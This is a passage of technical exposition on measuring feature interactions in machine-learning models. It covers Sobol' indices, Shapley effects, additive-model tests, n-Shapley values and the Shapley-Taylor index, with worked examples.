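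The harder part is to show that no functions are missing or superfluous. With infinitely many functions, a series might converge in one order but not another, or a tiny change in a function might require huge changes in its coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the $\xi_S$ form a Riesz basis, which rules out both problems. Every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion, and the size of the coefficients stays within fixed multiples of the size of the function. The component $f_S$ is the part of the expansion that uses the functions for $S$. If the features are independent, this decomposition is classical functional ANOVA.

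Only the functions are explicit here, not their coefficients. The functions for different sets can be correlated, so the coefficients can't be computed one at a time, and the densities are usually unknown. The paper estimates the densities from data, keeps only main effects and pairs, and fits the coefficients by least squares. On six public datasets, the fitted components explain between 85 and nearly 100 percent of the variance in the predictions of several kinds of model. This shows that the sum of the components is about right, but not that each component is.

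They do test their estimates against known components, in an example where one of three features is irrelevant. Their estimates come close to the true curves, but so do those of Kernel SHAP and the other methods they tried. The density in this example allows no correlation above one third, so the test can't show much about strongly dependent features. They leave open how fast the estimates improve with more data.

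The normal distribution in the income example doesn't satisfy their assumption, since it is unbounded and its density approaches zero, but the direct argument above covers that case. In general, though, the lower bound on the density is a strong restriction, because it excludes duplicate features and combinations of values that never occur. It still allows near-duplicates, such as two yes/no features that differ in only 1 percent of cases. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ then make the same prediction 99 percent of the time, yet generalized functional ANOVA assigns everything to the first feature in one model and everything to the second in the other. Conditional removal would divide the credit almost equally in both. Like marginal removal, generalized functional ANOVA therefore depends heavily on what a model does with rare inputs, on which it has had the least training.

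## Measuring how much interaction a model contains

Most models have too many components to inspect one by one, and the values of most components change from one input to the next. To measure how much interaction a model contains overall, we have to condense the components into a few numbers. The variance of the predictions is a good starting point because, when the features are independent, it equals the sum of the components' variances.

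### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

Take the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ again, this time with independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1. Its components are its three terms, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The predictions have a variance of 6, two thirds of which comes from the interaction.

Engineers who study simulations usually want a number per input, so that they know which uncertain quantity to measure better. Ilya Sobol' proposed two such indices in the early 1990s. Let $V_S$ be the variance of $f_S$ and $V$ the variance of the prediction. The first-order index counts only the feature's main effect, while the total index also counts every interaction the feature takes part in:

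$$\text{first-order}_i = \frac{V_i}{V}, \qquad \text{total}_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{S \ni i} V_S.$$

The first-order and total indices are the pure and full effects applied to variance instead of a single prediction. In the example, each feature has a first-order index of 1/6 and a total index of $(1+4)/6 = 5/6$. On average, learning only $x_1$ removes one sixth of the prediction's variance, and learning every feature except $x_1$ leaves five sixths of it.

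The first-order indices add up to 1/3, and the interaction accounts for the other 2/3 of the variance. The sum of the first-order indices is therefore a simple measure of how close a model is to being additive. The total indices add up to 5/3 because they count the interaction once for each of its two features.

Owen asked in 2014 what Shapley's rule would give if a group of features is worth the variance it explains. With independent features, it divides each variance equally among the features involved:

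$$\text{Shapley effect}_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{S \ni i} \frac{V_S}{|S|}.$$

The name "Shapley effect" comes from *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song et al., 2016). Each feature in the example has a Shapley effect of $(1 + 2)/6 = 1/2$, and the effects always add up to one. A feature's Shapley effect counts its main effect in full and its interactions in part, so it is at least the feature's first-order index and at most its total index. Owen points out that these bounds are useful in practice. Computing a Shapley effect exactly requires the explained variance of every set of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features, but the two indices take comparatively little computation.

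The bounds on a Shapley effect are more informative about interaction than the effect itself. The function $x_1 + x_2$ also gives each feature a Shapley effect of 1/2, but both indices are 1/2 too, rather than 1/6 and 5/6 as in the example. In *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, Rabitti and Borgonovo note that Shapley effects were defined only for individual inputs and carry no information about interactions, and they propose an additional index to measure interactions.

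A feature's Shapley effect is the covariance of its Shapley values with the prediction. It differs from the variance of those Shapley values, which Enouen and Liu suggest as a check on whether a feature matters anywhere in the data. In the example, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2$. Its covariance with the prediction is 3, half of the total variance of 6, while its own variance is 2, a third of the total. The variances of the two features' Shapley values add up to only 4, because both contain the term $x_1x_2$ and therefore vary together.

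### Variance with correlated features

With correlated features, the components are no longer orthogonal, so their variances no longer add up to the variance of the prediction. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue that Shapley effects avoid the resulting problems. They keep the same definition of worth, the variance that a set of features explains:

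$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

This is conditional removal, so we can return to the lender whose score is income alone, $f = x_1$, where income and schooling have a correlation of 0.6. Income explains all of the variance in the score, and schooling explains $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of it. A feature's total index is the variance left unexplained when all the other features are known.

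| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Schooling | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |

The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, so the difference between them no longer measures interaction. With two features, the Shapley effect is halfway between the indices, whichever is larger. Lamboni (2026) notes in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that the usual ordering fails for dependent inputs in general. Song and colleagues found in simulations that even both indices together can misrepresent how sensitive an output is to an input.

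Fumagalli and colleagues show exactly where the covariances enter. If we apply the inclusion-exclusion formula to the explained variances, the coefficient for a set $S$ is the variance of $f_S$ plus the covariances between all pairs of different components whose features together make up $S$. For income and schooling, the conditional components are $x_1$, $0.6x_2$ and $-0.6x_2$. The last of these has a variance of 0.36, and the covariances between the three possible pairs are 0.36, −0.36 and −0.36. Each covariance counts twice, as it does in the variance of any sum, so the coefficient is

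$$0.36 + 2\,(0.36 - 0.36 - 0.36) = -0.36.$$

This negative number equals the covariance between the interaction and the score, which Enouen and Liu use to separate synergy from redundancy. Shapley effects divide it equally between the two features, so income gets $1 - 0.18 = 0.82$ and schooling gets $0.36 - 0.18 = 0.18$.

No Shapley effect can be negative, because learning another feature's value never reduces the variance we can explain. Owen and Prieur consider this a major advantage over importance measures based on generalized functional ANOVA. Consider the function $x_1 - 2x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Its generalized components are its two terms. If we measure importance by each component's covariance with the prediction, $x_1$ gets −0.2 and $x_2$ gets 2.8. A feature the model ignores would get 0 and so rank above $x_1$, which the model uses.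 The Shapley effects, before dividing by the function's variance of 2.6, are 0.34 for $x_1$ and 2.26 for $x_2$.

Owen and Prieur's other argument is that Shapley effects still exist when some combinations of feature values never occur, because the explained variances still exist. Generalized functional ANOVA may have no unique solution in that case. Features that determine each other get equal Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with $10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. Nearly all of the output comes from the $x_1$ term, but each feature gets half the credit. They find this reasonable because the output can be written as a function of either feature alone.

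As with single predictions, conditional removal describes how well the features predict the score, not what the model computes. A negative coefficient also doesn't mean the model would predict better without the interaction. For the product $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.6, the coefficient is −0.08, but the best additive approximation leaves 22 percent of the variance unexplained.

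### The average degree of interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg measure interaction by the size of the components instead of by explained variance. They compute the components with marginal removal and ask how many features a typical component involves, giving larger components more weight. Leaving out the constant, their measure is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} |S|\,\bigl|f_S(X_S)\bigr|\Bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \bigl|f_S(X_S)\bigr|\Bigr]}.$$

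Suppose both features in $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ are independently 1 or −1 with equal chance. Each main effect has an absolute value of 1, and the interaction has an absolute value of 2. The average degree weighted by absolute value is $(1 + 1 + 2 \times 2)/4 = 1.5$. Weighting by variance instead gives $(1 + 1 + 2 \times 4)/6 \approx 1.67$, which is also the sum of the total Sobol' indices. The variance version is higher because squaring gives more weight to the largest component, the interaction.

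Since marginal removal recovers the curves of an additive model, such a model has an average degree of exactly 1 even when its features are correlated. This makes the average degree better than the explained variances for detecting interactions in a model. It still depends on the data, however. The product $x_1x_2$ has a degree of 2 when the features are independent, but a degree of 1.53 when their correlation is 0.6, because marginal removal then adds main effects.

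A model that can use interactions can represent more functions, so we might expect more accurate models to have a higher degree. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with four kinds of model: an additive model without interactions, gradient boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained each on four datasets small enough for reliable estimates of the components. Two came from Folktables, one on commuting times and one on incomes. The other two were German Credit and Iris, a dataset of flower measurements.

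The additive model did fairly well on all the datasets. On the more complex ones, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate, so some interaction seems to help. But the amount of interaction varied widely between models, and models with more of it were not reliably more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

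Sixteen combinations of model and dataset are too few to establish a general relationship, but the nearest-neighbour result is enough to show that a high degree does not indicate a good model. The nearest-neighbour model's high degree probably results from how the method works. A person in the data influences the prediction only if they are among the most similar people, and similarity depends on all features. If one feature moves them out of this group, their other features have no effect.

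A list of single-feature numbers will describe a model of high degree poorly, but the same example shows that such a model isn't always hard to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by listing the similar cases behind it.

### Income and location in Californian house prices

Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income has a large full effect but almost no main effect in a model of Californian house prices. The model consists of boosted trees and explains about 83 percent of the variance in prices. They use marginal removal, so the value of a set of features is the variance of the average prediction given those features. Unlike income, latitude and longitude have strong main effects.

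They also find a negative coefficient for the pair of latitude and longitude, which they take as a sign of redundancy. We can learn little about the model from this, because the features are correlated and the coefficient therefore also includes covariances. Consider the additive function $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, with standardised features and a correlation of −0.9. Each feature alone has a value of 1, but the sum has a variance of only 0.2, so the pair's coefficient is $0.2 - 1 - 1 = -1.8$. California runs from north-west to south-east, so its latitudes and longitudes have a strong negative correlation, and two main effects alone could produce a similar coefficient.

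The finding about income is more robust. If income had no main effect and took part in no interactions, removing it would change no predictions, so its full effect would be zero regardless of the correlations. A large full effect with a main effect near zero is therefore evidence that income interacts with other features.

A partial dependence plot of income for this model would be nearly flat, like the one for working days in the bike-share model. Either higher income raises the predicted price in some places and lowers it by about as much in others, or it barely affects the predicted price in most places. Both would be surprising for house prices, so it would be worth checking the result on a second model before drawing conclusions about the housing market.

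### What Shapley values can identify

None of these measures comes with a threshold above which a model has too much interaction for Shapley values to be useful. Enouen and Liu give a strict criterion for a class of functions that a model might be. They consider any question that divides the class in two, such as whether the prediction rises with income. According to their theorem, Shapley values can answer every such question only if the functions in the class have no interactions.

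The proof also applies to curves built from the Shapley values of many predictions. To get each curve, we start at one input, vary a single feature, and plot how its Shapley value changes. We then add the curves together as if they were the terms of an additive model. If the original model has no interactions, the curves are its main effects, and their sum equals the model minus its constant. In that case, the curves fully describe the model's shape.

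If the model has interactions, the same procedure produces the wrong function. For the model $x_1x_2$ with independent features that average zero, each feature's Shapley value is half the product, so the curves starting from $(1,1)$ are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$. The additive function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has the same curves. But at $(2,2)$ the product is 4 and the additive function is 2, so the curves don't determine how the model behaves when both features change.

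The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough to contain an additive function with the same curves. If the only candidates were $x_1x_2$ and the zero function, the curves would be enough to distinguish them. The proof also leaves out some information that users could have. The Shapley value of $x_2$ changes with $x_1$ for the product, but not for the additive function. By efficiency, someone who had all Shapley values at every input could even add them up to recover the model's predictions. The theorem therefore shows that one curve per feature is not enough to identify the model, although the full set of Shapley values can still reflect interactions.

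This differs from earlier impossibility results. Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2022 that the Shapley values at a single input can fail to reveal how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Enouen and Liu reply that this limitation comes from looking at only one point. Computing Shapley values along the feature's whole range can answer such questions, because the values add up to the prediction at every point. Enouen and Liu consider interactions between features that change together a more serious limitation.

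### Comparing a model with an additive one

Nobody knows in advance which class a model belongs to, so Enouen and Liu propose testing this by training an additive model without interactions on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, or can easily learn to reproduce its predictions, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. If the additive model is clearly worse, users should be wary of them.

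The experiments cover three prediction tasks. The first is to predict hourly bike-sharing demand from 13 features. The second is to use 11 features, such as altitude and soil, to identify which of seven types of tree grows on a plot of land in Colorado. The third is to recognise birds in photographs, either by species (200 classes) or by family (37 classes). The original models are neural networks.

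| Task | Measure | Original model | No interactions | Some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | Error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families | Accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The bike-sharing figures are errors, so lower is better, although the paper labels them $R^2$, which normally means the share of variance explained. With independent features, the smallest possible error of an additive model is the variance of the interactions it leaves out. For $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, this is two thirds of the total variance, the same figure that the Sobol' indices gave. The test therefore offers another way to measure interaction, and it does not require computing any components.

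For bike sharing and tree cover, additive models with a few interactions slightly outperform the neural network. The bike sharing model needs 20 terms with up to three features each, including the one for hour and working day. The tree cover model uses 50 terms with up to five features each. Both are still additive models in the broad sense. This is good evidence that the simple additive models fell short because they lacked interactions, not because they were badly trained.

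Enouen and Liu present tree cover as an example of redundancy, because altitude and soil type carry much of the same information. Alpine soils, for instance, occur only at high altitudes. But redundancy alone can't explain the 8-point gap in accuracy. In the lender's example, income and schooling are redundant, and an additive model is still perfect. An additive model loses accuracy only where the effect of one feature depends on another, so the tree cover data must also contain such interactions.

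The bird results are harder to interpret. The additive model scores each small patch of the image separately and adds up the scores. Its accuracy on species rises from 33.2 to 45.8 percent when it can combine neighbouring patches in two-by-two blocks, but three-by-three blocks add only one more percentage point. Recognising a species may depend on patches that are far apart, such as those showing the beak and the feet, or on many patches at once. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might also narrow the gap.

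They conclude that using Shapley values for this network loses at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. That wording is odd, because Shapley values explain the network's predictions without replacing them, and they add up to its actual output whatever its accuracy. The explanations lose information about how the patches work together. The accuracy gap suggests that the network contains a lot of interaction between patches, but it doesn't show how much any particular explanation leaves out.

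### Why passing the test is not enough

If the additive model was well trained, a failed test is fairly conclusive evidence that no additive model can match the original, and therefore that the original contains interactions. A passed test is much weaker evidence that it contains none, again because of correlated features.

Consider the product $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. The function is pure interaction in its formula, but because the two features are nearly equal, the product is nearly a square. The best additive approximation is

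$$0.9 + 0.497\,(x_1^2 - 1) + 0.497\,(x_2^2 - 1),$$

and it explains 98.9 percent of the variance. Anyone running the test would conclude that Shapley values are safe. At the input $(2, 1.5)$, which is typical of these data, the product is 3 and the approximation is 3.01. These are the Shapley values of the two features:

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.05 and 1.05 | 1.84 and 0.26 |
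| Additive approximation | 1.49 and 0.62 | 1.84 and 0.27 |

Under marginal removal, the Shapley values of the approximation are its own curves, by the recovery theorem, but they are not the Shapley values of the product. The two functions agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. At $(2,-2)$, for example, the product is −4 and the approximation is about 3.9. Marginal removal evaluates both functions at such inputs, which is why their Shapley values differ. So an additive approximation that matches the original model's accuracy, or even nearly matches its predictions, doesn't show that the original model is additive or that the original model's Shapley values describe it well.

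Under conditional removal, which Enouen and Liu use throughout, the two models have almost the same Shapley values, but these values don't match the additive model's curves, which are at 1.49 and 0.62. This problem occurs even when a model is exactly additive. In the lender's example, the score is income alone, so an additive model passes the test perfectly, but the Shapley value of schooling is still $0.3x_2$. Starting at $(0,0)$ and adding up the curves as in the proof gives $x_1 + 0.3x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

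Enouen and Liu's result about answering every question applies to functions without conditional interactions. When features are correlated, only some additive models meet that condition. The test checks only whether an additive model fits, which is a weaker requirement. The test would be sufficient if the features were independent and the additive model reproduced the original's predictions, not just its accuracy.

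That last distinction matters for classification because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different cases. In the tree-cover data, the neural network is wrong on 19.6 percent of plots and the additive model with interactions on 17.8 percent, so they could in principle disagree on up to 37.4 percent. Training the additive model on the original model's predictions is therefore a better test than comparing accuracies. For marginal removal, including inputs with shuffled feature values makes the test stricter, because the explanation will rely on inputs of this kind. In the product example, shuffling each feature separately would make the features independent, and the best additive model would then explain none of the variance.

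If an additive model passes the test by matching the neural network's accuracy, one can simply use it in place of the network, which Enouen and Liu also favour. Its curves then describe the model that makes the predictions, so one can read them directly without needing to know whether the network was additive too.

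## Numbers for groups of features: n-Shapley values and Shapley-Taylor

When no additive model can replace the original model, explaining the original requires numbers for groups of features as well as for single features. An interaction index is a rule that assigns these numbers. The user first chooses the explanation order $n$, the size of the largest group that gets a number. With ten features, order 1 gives 10 numbers, order 2 gives 55, and order 10 gives 1,023, one for each component of the functional decomposition except the constant.

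Order 2 is enough to distinguish the sum $x_1 + x_2$ from the product $x_1x_2$, which both gave each feature a Shapley value of 2 at the input $(2,2)$. n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index both report main effects of 2 and 2 for the sum. For the product, they report a pair interaction of 4 and no main effects. Interactions among more than $n$ features are harder to handle because an index of order $n$ has no terms for them. It has to spread them over smaller groups, and there are many ways to do that.

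The earlier example of pure and full effects, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, also works here. At the input $(1,1,1)$, each of its five terms is a component equal to 1, so the prediction is 5.

### The discrete derivative

Suppose we already know the features in some set $T$, and $i$ and $j$ are two features outside it. Write $\Delta_j(T)$ for what $j$ adds to $T$, which is $v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)$. The discrete derivative of $i$ and $j$ is how much this amount changes once we also know $i$:

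$$\delta_{ij}v(T) = \Delta_j(T \cup \{i\}) - \Delta_j(T).$$

It also equals what the two features add to $T$ together, minus what each adds separately. In the example, if $x_3$ is unknown, $x_2$ adds 2 when $x_1$ is known and 1 when it isn't, so the derivative for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $2 - 1 = 1$. If $x_3$ is known, $x_2$ adds 3 or 1, and the derivative is $3 - 1 = 2$.

For a larger group $S$, we start from $T$ and $S$ together and leave out each subset $K$ of $S$ in turn, with signs that alternate as in the inclusion-exclusion formula:

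$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{K \subseteq S} (-1)^{|K|}\, v\bigl((S \cup T) \setminus K\bigr).$$

For three features, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, interpret this as the change in the derivative of any two of them when the third becomes known, here $2 - 1 = 1$. A value of zero means that the third feature doesn't change how the other two interact, though the pairs may still interact.

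Writing $v$ as a sum of components gives

$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} f_{S \cup L}.$$

The derivative is therefore $f_S$ when no other features are known, and the sum of all components that involve every feature in $S$ when all other features are known. An index that gives one number for $S$ must assign a weight to each $T$.

### Four axioms, many indices

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, list versions of the Shapley axioms for groups. With the dummy axiom in the slightly stronger form that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use, they are:

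- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, every group's number is the same weighted sum of its numbers in those two.
- Symmetry: if $v$ treats features $i$ and $j$ alike, then adding $i$ to a group gives the same number as adding $j$ to it.
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount to every set gets that amount, and every larger group that contains it gets zero.
- Efficiency: the numbers of all non-empty groups with up to $n$ features add up to the prediction minus $v(\emptyset)$.

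For single features, the uniqueness proof used the game that pays 1 if all members of a set $R$ are present and 0 otherwise. Let us try the same proof for groups. By the dummy axiom, only groups inside $R$ can get anything. By symmetry, all groups of the same size inside $R$ get the same number, say $a_s$ for size $s$. If $R$ has $r$ members, efficiency requires

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\min(n,r)} \binom{r}{s}\, a_s = 1.$$

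At order 1, this equation reduces to $r a_1 = 1$, which determines $a_1$. At any higher order, the equation has several unknowns. For three features and order 2, it is $3a_1 + 3a_2 = 1$. One solution gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, another gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, and a third gives each feature −1/6 and each pair 1/2.

An index can satisfy all four axioms at every order without measuring any interactions, by giving each single feature its ordinary Shapley value and every larger group a zero. Any useful index therefore needs a further rule, and researchers don't agree on which one. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, describe the right extension of the Shapley value to groups as an open question.

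### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest interaction index predates explainable machine learning. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, the game theorist Guillermo Owen defined it for pairs of players, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) then derived it from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They show that any index satisfying the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$ and the number of players.

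To determine the weights, they require that single players get their Shapley values and add a recursive axiom. For a pair $i$ and $j$, this axiom sets the interaction equal to the Shapley value of $i$ in the game where $j$ is always present, minus the Shapley value of $i$ in the game where $j$ is absent. For a larger group, the rest of the group takes the place of $i$, so each interaction is computed from the interactions of groups with one fewer player.

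In the example, suppose $x_2$ is always known. Then $x_1$ adds 2 if it arrives before $x_3$ and 3 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 2.5. If $x_2$ is never known, $x_1$ always adds 1. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the difference, 1.5.

The general formula is

$$I(S) = \frac{1}{d-s+1} \sum_{T \cap S = \emptyset} \frac{\delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-s}{|T|}}.$$

Here $s$ is the size of $S$, and the sum runs over all sets $T$ that share no feature with $S$. The weights correspond to random orders of arrival. The members of $S$ are treated as one player, and this player and all the others arrive one at a time in random order. The index is the average, over all orders, of the derivative of $S$ at the set of players who arrived before $S$.

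This also shows what happens to a component. Take an interaction of size $t$ that includes all $s$ members of $S$. It enters the derivative only if its other $t - s$ features are already there when the tied player arrives. The tied player has to come last among $t - s + 1$ players, which happens with probability $1/(t-s+1)$. Writing $t$ for the size of $U$ and $s$ for the size of $S$, we get

$$I(S) = \sum_{U \supseteq S} \frac{f_U}{t-s+1}.$$

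For a single feature, this is the familiar share $1/t$. In the example, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets its own component plus half of the three-way component, 1.5 in total. The other two pairs get 0.5 each, although neither has its own component.

The recursive axiom is the least convincing part of this derivation. Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made", and replace it with a condition on groups of players that have an effect only when all their members are present. Such a group behaves like one player, so its interaction should equal the value of that player. This condition is more natural and leads to the same index.

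The shares used in the Shapley interaction index are still a choice. In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens propose an index that also agrees with the Shapley value on single players, but gives a group of size $s$ the share $s/t$ of an interaction among $t$ players. A pair then gets half of a four-way interaction, compared with a third under the Shapley interaction index.

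The numbers of the Shapley interaction index generally don't add up to the prediction. The single-feature numbers are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the difference between the prediction and $v(\emptyset)$. Efficiency therefore holds only if the numbers for all larger groups sum to zero. In the example, the Shapley values sum to 5 and the pairs add another 2.5, so the total at order 2 is 7.5, while the prediction is 5.

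This was deliberate. Grabisch and Roubens designed the index for decision problems with several criteria, where an analyst uses it to see whether two criteria reinforce or duplicate each other. For that purpose it only has to be a sensible average, but a reader who expects an explanation to break a prediction into parts needs a different index.

### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg repair the sum. Their n-Shapley values start from the ordinary Shapley values at order 1 and bring in larger groups one size at a time. At order $n$, each group of size $n$ gets its Shapley interaction index, and the numbers of smaller groups change to make room for it:

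$$\Phi_S^n = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = n,\\[4pt] \Phi_S^{n-1} + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{K} I(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < n. \end{cases}$$

The sum runs over all sets $K$ of $n - |S|$ features outside $S$, and $B_1, B_2, B_3, B_4, \dots$ are the Bernoulli numbers −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on.

They look arbitrary here, but efficiency dictates them. Suppose the numbers at order $n-1$ add up correctly. Going to order $n$ adds $I(U)$ for every group $U$ of size $n$, and each smaller group inside $U$ has to absorb some of it. A group of size $s$ absorbs $B_{n-s}$ times $I(U)$, and $U$ contains $\binom{n}{s}$ such groups, so the total stays the same only if

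$$1 + \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \binom{n}{s} B_{n-s} = 0.$$

For $n = 2$ this is $1 + 2B_1 = 0$, which gives $B_1 = -1/2$. For $n = 3$ it is $1 + 3B_1 + 3B_2 = 0$, which gives $B_2 = 1/6$. Each increase in $n$ adds one new constant, which the new equation determines.

These are the n-Shapley values of the example:

| Group | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
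| $x_3$ | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | | 1.5 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | | | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At order 3, which is $d$ here, the numbers are exactly the components. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this always happens at $n = d$. Game theorists already knew the formula behind this result. In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens use Bernoulli numbers to recover the components from the full list of Shapley interaction indices. Bordt and von Luxburg add the orders between 1 and $d$.

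To see what happens at those orders, follow a single component $f_U$ that consists of $S$ and $m$ further features. Unrolling the recursion, $\Phi_S^n$ is the sum of $B_k\, I(S \cup K)$ over all sets $K$ outside $S$ of size $k \le n - |S|$. The component enters $I(S \cup K)$ only if $K$ lies among its $m$ further features. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ such sets, and each contributes a share of $1/(m-k+1)$. The component's weight in $\Phi_S^n$ is therefore

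$$\sum_{k=0}^{\min(n-|S|,\,m)} \binom{m}{k} \frac{B_k}{m-k+1}.$$

If $U$ has at most $n$ features, the sum runs to $m$ and equals $\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m+1}{k}B_k$ with $B_0 = 1$, which is zero unless $m = 0$, by the definition of the Bernoulli numbers. So every group with up to $n$ features gets all of its own component and nothing from any other component of size $n$ or less. Only components with more than $n$ features contribute to the values of other groups.

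The binomial coefficient in the paper's formula has $n - |S|$ where it should have $m$. This appears to be a misprint, because with $n - |S|$ the order-2 numbers for a pure three-way interaction of 1 would add up to 1.75 instead of 1.

At order 2, an interaction of size $t > 2$ gives each of its pairs a share of $1/(t-1)$ and each of its features a negative share of $1/t - 1/2$. A three-way interaction of 1 adds 0.5 to each pair and subtracts 1/6 from each main effect, so the main effects in the middle column are 0.83 instead of 1. A four-way interaction of 1 subtracts 1/4 from each main effect. A negative main effect at order 2 may come entirely from a positive interaction among three or more features.

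Many people have used the case $n = 2$ without knowing the general one, because Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced it as SHAP interaction values in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They arrange the numbers in a table with a row and a column for each feature, split each pair's index equally between its two cells, and put the rest of each feature's Shapley value on the diagonal. In the example, the row for $x_1$ contains 0.83, 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to its Shapley value of 1.83. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the sum of their two cells, $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$.

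Bordt and von Luxburg show that, at every order, dividing each group's n-Shapley value equally among its members returns the ordinary Shapley values. The same holds for any index that satisfies the four group axioms. Equal division turns such an index into a rule for single features that is linear, symmetric and efficient and treats dummy features correctly, and the Shapley value is the only such rule. The indices therefore give each feature the same total but differ in how much of that total they assign to the feature alone.

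Bordt and von Luxburg use the division to draw bar charts that split each feature's bar into its main effect and its shares of interactions among two, three or more features. The charts make it easy to see that a random forest predicting incomes relies on interactions of very high order, but they generally don't show which features interact with each other.

They also redraw the dependence plot of age for their nearest-neighbour classifier at orders 1, 2, 4 and 10, and the scatter shrinks as the order rises.

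### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to satisfy efficiency. Let $n$ be the largest group size the index covers. A group with fewer than $n$ features gets its discrete derivative at the empty set, which is its component $f_S$. A group with exactly $n$ features gets the average of its discrete derivative over all orderings of the features, where the derivative in each ordering is taken at the set of features that come before every member of the group.

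At order 2, each feature in the example gets its main effect of 1. The derivative for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 2 if $x_3$ comes before both of them and 1 otherwise. In a random order, $x_3$ comes before both with probability 1/3, so the pair gets $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 4/3$. The other pairs get 1/3 each, and the total is $3 + 4/3 + 2/3 = 5$. The Shapley interaction index gave the first pair 1.5 because it treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one player, so $x_3$ only has to come before one player instead of two.

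How much of a larger interaction does each group get? Fix an order of arrival and consider an interaction of size $t \ge n$. A group of size $n$ has a nonzero derivative only if all other members of the interaction came before it, so the group must consist of the last $n$ members to arrive. Exactly one group meets this condition in any order, and it collects the whole interaction. All groups of size $n$ within the interaction are equally likely to be that group, so each gets the share

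$$\frac{1}{\binom{t}{n}}.$$

At order 1, the last member to arrive collects everything, as in the earlier proof for Shapley values, and the share is $1/t$. Averaging over the orders gives a formula without any reference to arrivals:

$$I^n(S) = \frac{n}{d} \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus S} \frac{\delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}} \qquad \text{for } |S| = n.$$

The uniqueness proof needs a fifth axiom, interaction distribution. For the game whose value is 1 when all members of $R$ are present and 0 otherwise, this axiom assigns zero to every group that is smaller than $n$ and strictly inside $R$. This leaves only one of the unknowns $a_s$ in the equation. If $R$ has fewer than $n$ members, only $R$ itself can have a nonzero value, so it gets 1. If $R$ has $n$ or more members, only the groups of size $n$ inside it can have nonzero values, and by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/\binom{r}{n}$.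 Linearity extends the result to every other game.

The axiom keeps large interactions out of the main effects, which is an advantage over n-Shapley values for anyone who wants a main effect to mean the same thing at every order above 1. But it assigns all interactions larger than $n$ to the groups of size $n$. At order 2, an interaction among ten features appears as 45 small pair interactions, which a reader can't distinguish from 45 real ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A higher order reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer.

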